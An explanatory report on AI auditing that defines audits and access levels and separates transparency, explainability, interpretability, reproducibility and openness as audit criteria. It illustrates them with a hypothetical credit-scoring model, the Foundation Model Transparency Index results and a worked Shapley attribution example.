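# Transparency, explainability, interpretability, reproducibility and openness as separate criteria in AI audits

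## What an AI audit is and what it examines

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria fixed beforehand. The idea comes from fields such as accounting and product safety, where people rely on an inspector's judgement about things they cannot inspect themselves. This problem is worse with AI. A system's developers know more about it than the company that buys it, and that company knows more than its customers or its regulator. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, presents audit as one way to narrow this gap in knowledge.

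Auditors can check an AI system for accuracy, bias, security or compliance with a particular law. They can also assess its transparency, explainability, interpretability, reproducibility and openness, which concern how far people can see into the system, understand it, repeat its results and obtain it. Auditors need to assess these five criteria separately, even though the words are almost interchangeable in everyday speech, because each requires different evidence and a system can meet one but fail another.

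### The parts of an audit

The standard definition of an audit comes from the international standards body ISO, whose *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describes it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) applies the idea to AI, where the auditor judges a system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. In both cases, an audit has an object, criteria, evidence, an auditor and an opinion. Suppose someone audits a model that a lender uses to score applicants for personal loans.

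The object of an audit is the thing under examination, and it needs a clear boundary. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules do not settle whether the auditor should test the tool alone, the whole hiring decision in which it plays a part, or some portion of that decision. The object also needs a date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An auditor might therefore define the object as "version 4 of the model, as the lender used it on personal loans in 2025" rather than just "the lender's model".

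Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. *The five elements*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, says suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, so that they allow reasonably consistent judgements. "The model shall be transparent" is unsuitable because two competent auditors could disagree about what would satisfy it. They would both check the same thing if the requirement were "The lender tells every refused applicant in writing the main reasons for the refusal". According to the DRCF, an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance, which is the practical reason for defining the five terms exactly.

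Evidence is information that bears on the criteria and can be verified by the auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets rules for audits of very large online platforms and search engines, counts data from documents, databases and IT systems as evidence, along with interviews and tests. Auditors usually work from samples because time and money are limited. For the refusal letters, the evidence might be two hundred refused applications, the letters sent, and the log of what the model computed for each application.

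The opinion is the auditor's overall judgement. Under the same EU rules, the auditor first reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. If any of these conclusions is negative, so is the overall opinion on the provider's obligations. The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, or explain why they could not.

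How much an audit opinion is worth depends on the work behind it, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far an opinion can be trusted. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception at the highest. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

### Who carries out the audit

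An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit or acts on its behalf. ISO asks that internal auditors be independent of the function they examine where practicable, so the lender's audit department may audit the scoring model, but the team that built the model should not. Internal auditors can often see a great deal, but their weakness is credibility. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats staffing as a balance between independence and information security.

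Some external auditors work under contract to the organisation they audit, as an accounting firm does. Others act on their own initiative and without permission. In 2021, for example, the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and recorded what the service recommended to them. In its 2022 paper the DRCF complained that, outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could enter the market for algorithm audits without proof of quality. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

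A regulator-led audit is also external, but a public authority runs it and may have the legal power to demand what a private auditor can only request. The UK's competition authority can require businesses to hand over data and code. Australia's consumer regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels paying Trivago higher commissions over the cheapest rates.

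Writers use the term "third-party audit" for more than one of these kinds of audit. Cen and Alur reserve it for audits by people the organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Brundage and colleagues apply it to audits by independent firms, including those the audited company pays. Readers should therefore check who chose the auditor and who paid.

### How an audit differs from an evaluation

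Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a system or the organisation operating it. If the lender's data scientists measure how often the model gives a high score to someone who later defaults, they have done an evaluation but not an audit, because nobody has compared the figure with a requirement and the data scientists have an interest in the result. Auditors can use evaluations as evidence. They can also use verifications, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming one specific claim, for instance that the lender trained the model on loans from 2018 to 2023.

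In practice, people use the term "audit" more loosely. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that an "audit" by a product team might better be called an evaluation or assurance exercise. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, note that work called an audit often lacks independent oversight. They reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover both the model and the system around it, and nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one.

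### What the auditor examines

A working AI system has several components, any of which can be faulty, although people speak of auditing "the AI" or "the algorithm" as if it were a single thing.

- **Training data** are the examples from which the model learns. The lender's are past loans, with what it knew about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid.
- **Code** prepares those data and runs the training. It also fixes what the training or ranking aims at, and a single choice there can matter a good deal. Around 2017, as Cen and Alur recount, part of Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which had the unintended effect of amplifying emotional posts.
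- **Weights** are the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its outputs. A simple scoring model may have a few dozen, a large language model billions. The data alone do not settle them: the same data can yield models that behave quite differently, depending on the other choices in training.
- **Serving software** runs the finished model. The lender's software takes in an application, fetches the credit record, fills in missing fields and passes everything to the model. In a chatbot this layer may also hold standing instructions and filters that block some requests.
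- **The product** is what people actually meet. For the lender it includes the cut-off score, the loan officer who can overrule the model, and the letter to the applicant.
- **The organisation's records** show who approved the model, what tests it went through, what complaints came in and what changed afterwards.

An auditor who examines only the weights can miss many problems in the rest of the system. Suppose the lender's model expects yearly income but the serving software sends it monthly income. Applicants will get wrong scores even though the model is sound. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one part alone. Existing practice makes this error more likely. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

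The DRCF makes a similar point about mortgages, where a regulator cares how an algorithm reaches its result and how that result fits into the wider decision, including what a human reviewer does with it before the customer gets an answer.

### What access the auditor has

An auditor may have several kinds of access to an AI system at once. With **black-box access**, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts. With **grey-box access**, the auditor also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. With **white-box access**, the auditor can inspect all the internals, including the weights and the intermediate values that the model computes, and can train the model further to see how it changes.

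The fourth kind is access to **documents and staff**. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to contextual information about a system "outside-the-box" access, and includes documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues list many other sources, including board minutes, approval emails, compute logs and interviews with employees. The EU's platform rules go further than most arrangements by requiring the audited company to give the auditor access to its data, IT systems, testing environments, personnel and premises.

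An auditor can have full access to a system, meaning they can run any analysis on it, without being able to copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

Researchers define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, Casper and colleagues exclude it, and Cen and Alur say that white-box access typically excludes it. If an audit report describes the access only as "white-box", readers therefore cannot tell whether the auditor saw the training data.

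"Black box" can mean a system from which an outsider can get only outputs, or a model whose workings nobody can follow even with access to every weight. Calling the first a closed box and the second an opaque box avoids confusion. The owner can solve the first problem by granting access, but more access does not make an opaque box easier to understand.

### Auditability

Access is of little use without records to examine. Auditability means having the records, access and design features needed to audit a system. The lender's model is auditable to the extent that the lender kept the training data, labelled each version of the model, logged the scores and can say who approved what.

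An auditor can determine whether a system meets each of the five criteria only if the system is auditable, so auditability is a precondition for findings rather than a sixth criterion. If the lender kept no copies of its refusal letters and no log of its scores, the auditor may be unable to say whether applicants received reasons. The auditor should then give no opinion and explain why, rather than give a negative opinion, which also requires evidence.

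Verma and colleagues separate the ideas in much the same way. For them, auditability is a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. An opaque model with excellent records can be highly auditable, and an auditor may well conclude that nobody can follow how it decides. Where a law requires records and logs, an auditor can check for those too, but even a lender's perfect logs only make it possible to assess its system on the other criteria.

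### Five criteria, five questions

The table gives each criterion one question and then puts it to the lender.

| Criterion | Question | For the lender's credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Does relevant information about the system reach the people who need it? | Do applicants know that a model scores them, and does the regulator know what data it uses? |
| Explainability | Can a given audience come to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour? | Can a refused applicant understand why the model gave her a low score? |
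| Interpretability | Can a person follow how the model decides from its own structure? | Can an analyst trace the path from an application to its score by reading the model itself? |
| Reproducibility | Does another party with the same materials and method get the same result, within a stated tolerance? | If a second team retrains the model with the same data and code, do its scores match to within, say, one point? |
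| Openness | May outsiders obtain, study, use, change and share the system's components? | Can a university researcher download the model, test it and publish a corrected version? |

A system can meet one of these criteria and not another. For example, a lender might score people with a one-page table of points that any employee can work through by hand, but show the table to no one outside the firm. Its model is interpretable but not open, and whether it is transparent depends on what else the lender tells applicants and the regulator.

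Official documents separate the five terms less clearly. For example, the 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI list explainability under transparency. An auditor who finds one of these terms in a requirement therefore has to work out what its drafters meant by it.

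## Transparency: whether the right people are given the right information

ISO/IEC 22989, the standard in which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out the basic vocabulary of AI, defines transparency as the property of a system that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". A newer standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025), repeats the definition. The information can concern the system's features, limitations, data or design choices. Stakeholders include customers, users, regulators and society at large.

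*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a slightly weaker definition. It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. Suppose the lender from the previous section lists the data its model uses on an obscure page of its website. A refused applicant who never finds the page has not received the list, even though it was available to her. NIST asks for more from what it calls meaningful transparency, which gives people information at a level that suits their role and knowledge.

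NIST also distinguishes transparency, which can answer "what happened" in the system, from explainability, which can answer how the system made a decision, and interpretability, which can answer why. NIST uses "interpretability" in a sense of its own. In the lender's case, a record of what happened might show that version 4 of the model gave an application 512 points on 3 March, that the cut-off was 540, and that the loan officer did not overrule the result. A regulator with this record knows what occurred and who was responsible, but cannot tell from it why the score was 512 and not 560. NIST is now revising the framework, so its wording may change.

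### Transparent to whom

A system is transparent to particular people, and different people need different information. Suppose the lender bought its scoring model from a software vendor. The applicant needs to know that a model scored her, which facts about her it used, and how to correct any that are wrong. The lender needs to know what kinds of loan the model was built for, how often it goes wrong, and what changes with each version. The auditor needs test results, the methods used to produce them, logs, and approval records. Giving the applicant the auditor's files would probably leave her no better informed.

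ISO/IEC 12792 similarly justifies disclosure on the grounds that it lets customers judge whether a system suits their situation and auditors assess whether it meets requirements. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, cite a report for the European Parliament that distinguishes transparency for everyone, regulatory staff, outside forensic investigators and researchers. They also warn against relying too much on the public's own knowledge of AI. If users must educate themselves, keep up with the technology and act on what they learn, scrutiny may fall to individuals instead of institutions.

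*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, meaning people who will question what they read. A transparency criterion should therefore name the recipient as well as the information, for example "before the sale, the vendor gives every lender the model's error rates for each age group".

### The four levels of ISO/IEC 12792

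ISO and IEC drew up the 2025 standard with the European standards body CEN. It sorts the information someone might disclose about an AI system into four levels. The lender examples do not come from the standard.

| Level | Some of the items | What one item could mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | Labour practices: who checked the old loan records by hand, and on what terms |
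| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, logging, governance | Precluded uses: the vendor rules out scoring business loans |
| Model | Features extracted from the input, algorithm, hardware, functional correctness | Features: the facts that the model derives from an application and a credit record |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases and limitations, maintenance | Provenance: the training data are loans that the lender made from 2018 to 2023 |

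Keeping the levels separate can help readers catch errors. In the previous section, the serving software sent monthly income to a model designed for yearly income. The standard has separate items for the whole system's expected inputs and the model's input format, so a reader could catch the error by comparing them. Datasets have their own level because people can document them on their own, which makes sense when several models use the same loan records.

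The standard is a taxonomy that names and defines each item and relates it to what different stakeholders want to know. An auditor still needs a law, contract or policy that specifies which items the vendor must provide, and to whom.

### The forms that disclosure takes

A **model card** is a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how well it performs overall and for different groups of people, and where it should not be used. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A **datasheet** describes why a dataset was collected, where the data came from and how they were cleaned. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018. A **system card** covers a model and the safeguards around it, and AI companies often publish one when they release a model. A **public register** lists the AI systems that an organisation, usually a government, uses. Amsterdam and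 Helsinki both opened one in 2020. Registers help people who do not know that a system exists and so would not look for its model card.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that many companies publish model cards or technical reports that leave out essential facts about the model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies can also disclose less in later documents of the same kind. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated classifiers looked for misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned offenders. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for OpenAI's later model o3.

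### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) is the best-known attempt to quantify disclosure. It was launched in October 2023 to bring empirical data to a muddled debate. It scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, against 100 indicators.

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run took, and another is whether it publishes statistics on how it enforces its usage policy. Each satisfied indicator earns one point.

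For that edition the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own flagship models, and the team wrote reports on six others from public sources. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

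| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The team searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies wrote 7 reports, the team wrote 6 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in scores between editions are hard to interpret. The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), kept the 100 indicators but asked companies for reports, in which each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025 the team made many indicators stricter, kept only nine unchanged and introduced 55 new ones, so the 17-point fall partly reflects a harder test.

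There is better evidence that disclosure did get worse. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Scores varied widely between companies in 2025. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM earned every point for disclosing what goes into its model, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that companies mostly choose how much to disclose, since market conditions neither require nor prevent extensive disclosure. Commercial incentives still seem to matter somewhat, as the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that sell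 to both businesses and consumers. One explanation is that businesses that build products on a model take on its risks and want to know about them.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, scoring an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing its size, composition and accessibility. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used for the final training run. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could publish this figure for each of their models right away, because they already know it.

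### What a score does not measure

A high score does not show that a company's disclosures are true or that the company behaves well. The scorers compare the disclosures with the wording of the indicator, and their method does not include inspecting the company's internal records. A company can also earn a point by disclosing an alarming fact, or by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

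The index also covers only public information, because Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information, a narrower definition than ISO/IEC's. A company that told its regulator and business customers everything but published nothing would get no credit in the index.

Some of the index's points cover what this report treats as separate criteria. One is for releasing the model's weights, which is a matter of openness, and others are for evaluations that outsiders can reproduce. Still, releasing weights did not always go with a high transparency score. The five developers that released the weights of their flagship models scored higher on average than the other eight, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half, while Writer came second without releasing its weights.

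Finally, scores depend partly on who wrote the report. Companies whose reports the team wrote scored about half as high as companies that wrote their own. The lower-scoring companies may be more secretive, but a company that fills in the form can also reveal things that no outside search would find. Every indicator also counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for revealing the size of its training data. For a particular question, the individual indicators are more useful than the total score.

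### Three hard cases

**The documentation is complete but false.** Suppose the vendor's model card covers every item in ISO/IEC 12792 but states that the model doesn't use applicants' postcodes, when it does. A reviewer with a checklist would pass the card. By ISO/IEC's definition, the vendor has failed on that item, because a false statement gives the lender no relevant information about the system it bought. The lender may even be worse off than if the vendor had said nothing, because the lender might then have tested the system itself. An honest mistake has much the same effect, such as a card that still describes version 3 after the lender has moved to version 4. An auditor therefore has to compare the documents with the system, and the criterion should require accurate disclosure.

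Demanding disclosure may encourage dishonesty. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that transparency makes people hide their actual reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen is mainly concerned with experts who must answer to the general public, so the worry applies more to a lender defending its policy in the newspapers than to a vendor giving test logs to an auditor.

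**A disclosure can be too long for any reader to use, by accident or by design.** In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) describe organisations that meet a disclosure rule by releasing so much material that readers cannot find the part that matters. Ordinary readers give up with far less material than that. Larsson and colleagues report research in which users disregarded the information in privacy notices altogether because there was so much of it.

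Specialists also have trouble finding public information. When the index team searched for information on six companies in 2025, it had an AI agent run the same search. For each company, the agent found information on an average of 13 indicators that the researchers had missed, and the researchers found information on an average of eight that the agent had missed. The researchers knew exactly which 100 questions they wanted to answer and spent weeks on the search, advantages that a refused loan applicant doesn't have.

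The same documents can therefore be transparent to an auditor who has a month to study them but useless to an applicant. Better search tools may make them usable by more people, although the agent also returned irrelevant material that took expertise to weed out. Summaries can also help. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of trading cards, condenses what AI companies report about their models so that readers can compare them and spot gaps.

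An auditor may have full access to a system while the public has none. Whether this is enough depends on what the public needs. People may only need to know that a competent outsider checked the model for security flaws, and publishing the details could help attackers. The auditor can then issue what ISO/IEC call an attestation, a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. But an attestation contains very little information, and someone refused a loan cannot learn from it which facts about her the lender used. People who rely on it must also trust the auditor instead of the lender, so they at least need to know who the auditor was, who paid for the audit, what the criteria were and how much access the auditor had.

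Companies' reasons for secrecy often apply only to publication. Google told the index team that details of its training data could help people poison the data, and that figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers reverse-engineer its models. Neither risk is a strong reason to withhold this information from an auditor who is bound to confidentiality and keeps it secure.

### The critique of transparency as an ideal

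Ananny and Crawford doubt that seeing a system helps control it as much as people hope. They find that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, and that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern the system and hold it accountable. They list ten ways this reasoning can fail.

Several limits of transparency have to do with power. Disclosure is supposed to shame wrongdoers into changing, but some organisations can tolerate the shame. If a corrupt practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may simply become more cynical. Disclosure can also expose vulnerable people to those who would harm them. And it puts a heavy burden on individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and compare it with what other organisations disclose.

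Transparency is also limited by what people can learn from inspecting a system. Ananny and Crawford recall that Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, and that engineers of such image-recognition systems could not say precisely where the problem arose, despite having total access. Even the complete code and training data show a system only at one moment, while the system and its users keep changing. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the people, institutions and software that make up a system, instead of only the algorithm.

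Parts of this critique are consistent with ISO/IEC's definition. If a company floods its readers with documents, or leaves applicants to interpret a technical report, the relevant information has not reached them, so the company has not been transparent to them. The engineers' difficulty shows that transparency does not guarantee interpretability. The context and system levels of ISO/IEC 12792 also make it partly possible to look across a system.

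The objection about power is harder to answer. Suppose the lender truthfully tells every applicant that its model gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. If no law forbids this and no other lender will accept them, the applicants understand the practice but can do nothing about it. NIST's claims are modest enough to be compatible with this objection. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency and that people often need transparency to get a wrong decision corrected, but also that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. Ananny and Crawford mostly criticize the stronger claim that transparency is enough.

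One partial reply to the critique is that outsiders should be able to check a company's disclosures against evidence. The 2025 index partly includes this in its scoring. A company earns one point for publishing evaluations of its model's capabilities, and another for releasing the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Twelve of the 13 companies earned the first point, but only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the second. Only IBM earned the equivalent point for its evaluations of risk, and no company earned it for evaluations of safeguards. Outsiders therefore have to trust much of what these companies report about their models.

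Verifiability would help with the false model card, because the lender could change the postcode on an application, run the model again and see whether the score moved. Verifiability would also make it riskier to invent reasons, because someone might find out. Not everyone has to be able to check everything, so logs full of applicants' financial details should go to an auditor, who can check them on other people's behalf. But applicants who can prove that the model penalises their postcode still need a regulator, a court or a contract that can make the lender stop.

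## Explainability: whether people can be given the reasons for an output

Explainability concerns whether people can find out why a system produced an output. A lender can tell an applicant that a model scored her, list the data it used and publish its error rates, and she may still not know why the model turned her down. The technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025) counts a system as explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for what it does.

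Like transparency, explainability therefore depends on the audience. A chart of how forty features moved a score may explain a loan refusal to the lender's analysts but mean nothing to the applicant, so the finding "the system is explainable" is incomplete unless the auditor says to whom. The definition also requires that the person understand the explanation, so sending the applicant the chart would not be enough.

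Writers disagree about what "explainability" covers. ISO/IEC uses it as an umbrella term that includes interpretability. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt instead uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model produced an output, and reserves "transparency" for information about the people and organisations behind a system.

### Rationales and justifications

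ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of the specification distinguishes two meanings of "reason". A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information that would be enough for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected the system.

Suppose the lender's policy lets it refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income. An applicant's debts come to 60% of hers, and the refusal letter cites them. Her debts justify the refusal, but the model marked her down because of her postcode and would have done so even if she had owed nothing. The letter is accurate about her debts and the policy, yet she could spend two years paying off the debts and the lender would refuse her again.

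The draft defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification in a form people can understand. A system could therefore count as explainable if it provides only justifications. An auditor who wants to know what drove the decisions should explicitly ask for rationales. The auditor should expect these to be harder to check than justifications, because they have to be tested against the model rather than against the policy and the applicant's file.

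The same gap appears when AI systems cite sources. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) note that a passage can support a claim even when the model produced the claim from memory. They cite Wallat and colleagues (2025), who found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect reliance on the cited text. A reader who follows such a citation can see that the passage supports the claim, but can't tell where the model got it.

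### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as one applicant's score. A global explanation describes how the model generally reaches its outputs, for instance that debt has the most influence, then income, then missed payments. The applicant usually wants a local explanation, while a regulator worried about bias across thousands of refusals needs a global one. Neither can replace the other. For example, debt may have the most influence on average but have had no effect on a particular refusal.

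Post-hoc explanations come from analysing a model after it has been trained. People mostly use them for opaque models, since a model simple enough to follow directly can serve as its own explanation. Many post-hoc methods work even on a closed box, where the analyst sees only outputs. To explain an applicant's score, LIME, a common method, makes many small changes to the applicant's details, records the score each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that, for similar applicants, each extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by about two points.

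Mittelstadt points out that such a formula is a simplified copy of the model. Philosophers normally use "explanation" to mean a statement of what caused something, and people can derive such statements from the copy, but only where the copy is accurate. A formula fitted around someone who owes £14,000 may be badly wrong for someone who owes £100,000. A formula that covered both people would have to be more complicated or less accurate.

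### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out for NIST what an explainable system should do.

| Principle | What the system should do | How the lender could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process | The letter says only that the application was unsuccessful |
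| Meaningful | Give explanations that the intended recipients understand | The letter lists forty feature codes |
| Explanation accuracy | Give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output | The letter blames debt when the postcode decided the score |
| Knowledge limits | Operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough | The model scores a business loan, although its vendor built it for personal loans |

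The first principle sets no standard of quality, so an explanation can satisfy it and still be wrong or unreadable. The second and third, which require explanations to be understandable and accurate, often conflict. A full account of how forty features interacted would be accurate but useless to most applicants, while a one-line reason would leave almost everything out. Phillips and colleagues accept this conflict and let the level of detail vary with the audience. That seems right as long as simplifying doesn't change the reason. For example, "mainly your debts" is a fair summary only if debt dominated the decision.

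An explanation can also be accurate when the decision is wrong, and such an explanation can be very useful. For example, when the serving software sent the model monthly income instead of yearly income, a letter that read "we refused you because your yearly income is £2,500" would have described the model's behaviour correctly, and the applicant would have spotted the error at once.

Under the fourth principle, Phillips and colleagues want a system to detect both inputs it was not designed for and inputs on which its confidence is too low, and to report this instead of giving an answer. Without this safeguard, a model may return a score for an input it was not designed for, and a post-hoc method will generate an explanation for that score too.

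Human decision-makers do not set an especially high standard for explanations. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgements and found those explanations largely unreliable. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of his debts may also be offering a justification rather than her actual reason.

### A Shapley attribution, step by step

Suppose a simplified version of the lender's model uses two features, income and debt, to score people from 0 to 100, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 45. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £14,000 and scores 35. A Shapley attribution divides the difference between her score and a starting score among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its players. SHAP, a widely used tool, treats the features as the players and the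 model's output as the winnings.

The method needs a score for every combination of known and unknown features:

| What the model knows about her | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Debt only | 30 |
| Both | 35 |

How much a feature changes the score depends on which features the model already has. If income is added first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, and debt then lowers it to 35. If debt is added first, it lowers the score from 50 to 30, and income then raises it to 35. Neither order is more correct, so Shapley's rule averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

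| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +10 | −25 |
| Debt, then income | +5 | −20 |
| Average | +7.5 | −22.5 |

Income therefore contributes (10 + 5) / 2 = +7.5 points, and debt contributes (−25 − 20) / 2 = −22.5. Together they make −15, which is the change from 50 to 35. For any model, the contributions add up to the whole change, with no part counted twice, and this is much of the method's appeal.

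Income's average contribution of +7.5 doesn't show that its effect depends on her debt. Income added ten points when the model had no information about her debt and only five when it did, so the model adds fewer points for income when someone owes this much.

Someone also has to decide how to represent an "unknown" input. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with a default value, or tries values from other applicants and averages the results. The starting score of 50 might then be the average for everyone who applied, and the contributions would add up to −15, because the woman scored 35. If the analyst compared her only with applicants the lender approved, whose average might be 70, the contributions would have to add up to −35, even though the model and her score had not changed. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret if its baseline is not reported.

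Computing Shapley values exactly is often impractical because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, and thirty features have more than a billion. Software usually estimates the values from a sample instead, so two runs can give slightly different answers.

### Counterfactual explanations

The attribution doesn't show the applicant what to do. The −22.5 for debt doesn't mean that clearing her debt would add 22.5 points, because the comparison is with a score calculated without information about her debt, not with the score she would get if she had none.

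A counterfactual explanation answers her question more directly, by describing a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Hers might be, "If you had owed £9,000 instead of £14,000, you would have scored 46 and we would have approved the loan." She doesn't need to understand scores, averages or features to use it. Anyone who can run the model can easily check the explanation by entering £9,000 and looking at the result.

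Many counterfactuals can be true at once. An income of £41,000 with the same debt might also have been enough, or £35,000 with a debt of £11,000. Methods usually select the counterfactual closest to the real application, but someone must decide whether £5,000 less debt is a smaller change than £11,000 more income. The closest counterfactual may also require a change that the applicant cannot make. She cannot act on "If you had been ten years older", even if it is true, but it would be useful to an auditor looking for age discrimination.

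Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactuals need not reveal a model's inner workings, which helps companies protect trade secrets. But they also warn that many explanations combined could expose how a system works. For example, a few hundred counterfactuals would show fairly well where this lender's cut-off runs.

That secrecy means a counterfactual gives only a small part of the reason for a decision. It shows that this applicant would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt, but not whether the model also counted her postcode. An auditor might therefore ask for counterfactuals that vary only the postcode, whatever the lender sends to applicants.

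### How to judge an explanation

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. One test is to use the explanation to predict the model's decisions on new applications and count how often the predictions are right. ISO/IEC's draft calls this kind of match behavioural accuracy. A high score doesn't show that the explanation gives the right reason. If people in certain postcodes tend to have low incomes, an explanation that mentions only income might predict 95% of the decisions of a model that uses only postcodes.

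Better tests change the input or the model and check the effect. Phillips and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers deleted the pixels that an explanation had marked as most important and measured how far the image classifier's score fell. For the lender, the equivalent is to change the postcode and keep income the same. Other researchers scrambled part of the model and checked whether the explanation changed too. An explanation that stays the same when the model changes probably didn't describe the original model.

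Fidelity tests matter all the more because, as Phillips and colleagues warn, people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's biases.

Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. If two refused applicants differ by £10 of income and have the same score, but one letter gives debt as the reason and the other gives a short time in the job, an auditor has reason to distrust at least one of the letters. Researchers test stability by adding a little random noise to an input and measuring how much the explanation changes. A stable explanation can still be wrong, since a letter that gives debt as the reason for every refusal is perfectly stable. Some models also change abruptly at a threshold, and a faithful explanation of them should change abruptly too.

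An explanation can be faithful and stable and still do nobody any good, so the remaining test is whether people understand more or decide better when they have it. Researchers have measured this in several ways:

- They ask people to predict the model's output for a given input, which is known as forward simulation.
- They show people an input and its output, change the input, and ask what the model would do now.
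- They give people a real task, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and compare accuracy with and without the explanation.
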